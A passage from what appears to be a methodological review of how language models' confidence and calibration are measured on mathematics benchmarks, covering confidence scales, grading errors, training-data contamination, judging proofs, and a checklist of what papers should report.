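| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
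| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The scale from 0 to 20 gave the best ratio for every model, and the scale from 60 to 100 gave the worst. On the 60 to 100 scale, the models' answers still clustered near the top, although an answer of 90 meant only 75% confidence. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21.2% of a model's responses were clearly outside the range.

The ratios are weak evidence. Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how confidence differs between right and wrong answers, and Cacioli argues that such a ratio is not meaningful. Dai and Wang also report suspiciously low accuracies on GSM8K. GPT-5.2 got only 78% right, less than the small model Damani and colleagues trained, so the prompt or the grading may have been at fault. The clustering is much better established because several other studies have found it. Anyone comparing models should therefore use the same scale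 for all of them and publish the distribution of confidence values.

### Marking the answers

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and gives every answer 90% confidence. If the grading program rejects a tenth of the right answers, the recorded success rate is 81%. The model then has an ECE of 0.09, entirely because of the grading.

Most grading problems arise when answers are expressions rather than plain numbers. The grading rule for MATH in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares plain numbers by value but does not recognise every equivalent form of an expression, so it might reject √8 when the reference answer is 2√2. Such rules can affect how models rank, as happened when Cacioli corrected a grading program.

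MathArena originally graded answers with a program that recognised equivalent expressions, but it became unreliable as the answers became more complicated. Dekoninck and colleagues replaced it with a language model, whose verdicts on earlier editions agreed with the true label 99.65% of the time. The remaining errors can still matter on a saturated set. If a model gets 3% of its answers wrong and every grading error rejects a right answer, about a tenth of the model's recorded mistakes are grading errors.

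Using more problems does not remove systematic grading errors. In *U-MATH* (2024), the language models that graded solutions to university-level problems were more accurate on those by Llama models than on those by Qwen models. A comparison between the two families would remain biased however many problems it included. Checking a sample of each model's grades by hand would reveal the bias.

Researchers sometimes exclude responses or problems that they cannot grade. *Auditing the Judge* excludes 1,682 of 63,876 responses, including any that the length limit cut off. Solutions to hard problems are probably cut off more often, so this would make the remaining set easier. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) excludes Omni-MATH problems that depend on a figure or have a family of numbers as the answer. This is reasonable, but the scores then apply only to the remaining problems.

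Limits on what a model may do can make it seem poorly calibrated too. Dekoninck and colleagues at first let models use a programming tool up to 20 times on each problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Raising the limit to 200 increased DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 25% to 50%. The model would have seemed badly overconfident under the lower limit if it had given 50% confidence without taking that limit into account.

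Multiple choice makes grading easy but gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, getting ten of them right. It gives 100% confidence to the answers it knows and 25% to its guesses, which is the best it could do. Its AUROC is only 0.93, because the lucky guesses tie with the unlucky ones, and its Brier score is 0.075. If the same questions had no options and the model gave 0% confidence to the 40 it could not answer, it would have a perfect AUROC of 1 and a perfect Brier score of 0.

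Models may also favour certain answer positions, such as the first option. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by asking about each option separately, which takes four prompts for every four-choice question.

### Solutions in the training data

A model may have seen published solutions to the test problems during training, which raises its accuracy and can also make its self-monitoring look better. Suppose it has memorized the answers to 40 of 100 problems and gives them 100% confidence. It gives 50% confidence to each of its other 60 answers, and half of them are correct. Its AUROC is 0.79 on the full set but would be 0.5 on new problems.

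The size of this effect is hard to measure. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its training cutoff than on later ones. But only 29 of the problems came after the cutoffs of all three models tested, and for some competitions the difference was mixed or reversed, perhaps because difficulty varied from year to year. Earlier work on MathArena found signs that models had seen 2024 AIME problems in training, and several of the training experiments used that exam as a test.

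MathArena now retires each monthly edition of ArXivMath after three months and blocks internet access during testing. Scores on editions from before and after a model's release have almost always been consistent, which suggests that these measures work. However, new sets are small. The August edition has 57 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 points at 80% accuracy. Pooling the 157 questions from the three active editions reduces it to about 3 points.

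### Proofs

A proof has no single answer to compare with a reference, and graders can disagree about how serious a gap is. When language models graded solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, different models gave the same solutions quite different scores. Dekoninck and colleagues compared these scores with ones that people had reviewed.

| Author of the solutions | After human review | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
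|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

If Claude had expected to earn 60% of the points, it would have been overconfident by 13 percentage points under the reviewed scores and underconfident by 6 under Gemini's scores. GPT-5.4's scores were nearly identical to the reviewed ones, but the reviewers had seen the judges' explanations, so the reviewed scores were not fully independent of the judges' scores.

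Proofs by real students seem harder for models to judge. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that language models deviated from the official scores much more than human graders did. In 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro's score was at least two points off, the most common cause (26 cases) was disagreement about how serious an error was. The model often gave partial credit for reasoning the student had not supplied.

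One remedy is to turn a proof into a question with a checkable answer. *Mask-Proof* (2026) hides formulas in a proof and has a model restore them. Its automatic judge matched expert judgments on 96.8% of the restored formulas, and scores for seven models had a rank correlation of 0.79 with expert grades for full proofs. But restoring a formula is a different task from writing a proof, so a model's confidence in its restored formulas may not predict whether it can write a correct proof.

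Lean removes the need for a judge but limits the choice of problems. Dekoninck and colleagues keep only statements whose proofs people could reasonably write in Lean. Even so, the best score on their September set was 47.2%, which leaves plenty of errors that a model's confidence could be used to identify.

BrokenArXiv gives models statements to prove that are known to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so a judge only has to decide whether the model claimed to have one. In the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 of them and said it could not find a proof in the other 91. But because every statement is false, a model that doubted every statement would also do well. In an earlier variant that mixed true and false statements, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 81.3% of the true ones correctly and 60.7% of the false ones.

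### What to report

A paper that gives calibration or Brier scores for mathematical problems should state:

- which edition of the problem set it used, and whether the problems appeared before the end of the model's training data
- how the researchers chose the problems, and whether any model's successes or failures influenced the choice
- the number of problems, the number of runs per problem, and any groups of related problems
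- accuracy and average confidence, overall and at each level of difficulty
- the Brier score beside that of a constant forecast, the AUROC, and the ECE with its bins and any correction for bias
- intervals based on resampling problems rather than runs, and paired comparisons between models
- the exact confidence prompt and scale, whether the model had already attempted the problem, and how often it gave each value
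- limits on response length and tool use
- the grading rule, its error rate for each model in a sample checked by hand, and the number of responses excluded for each reason
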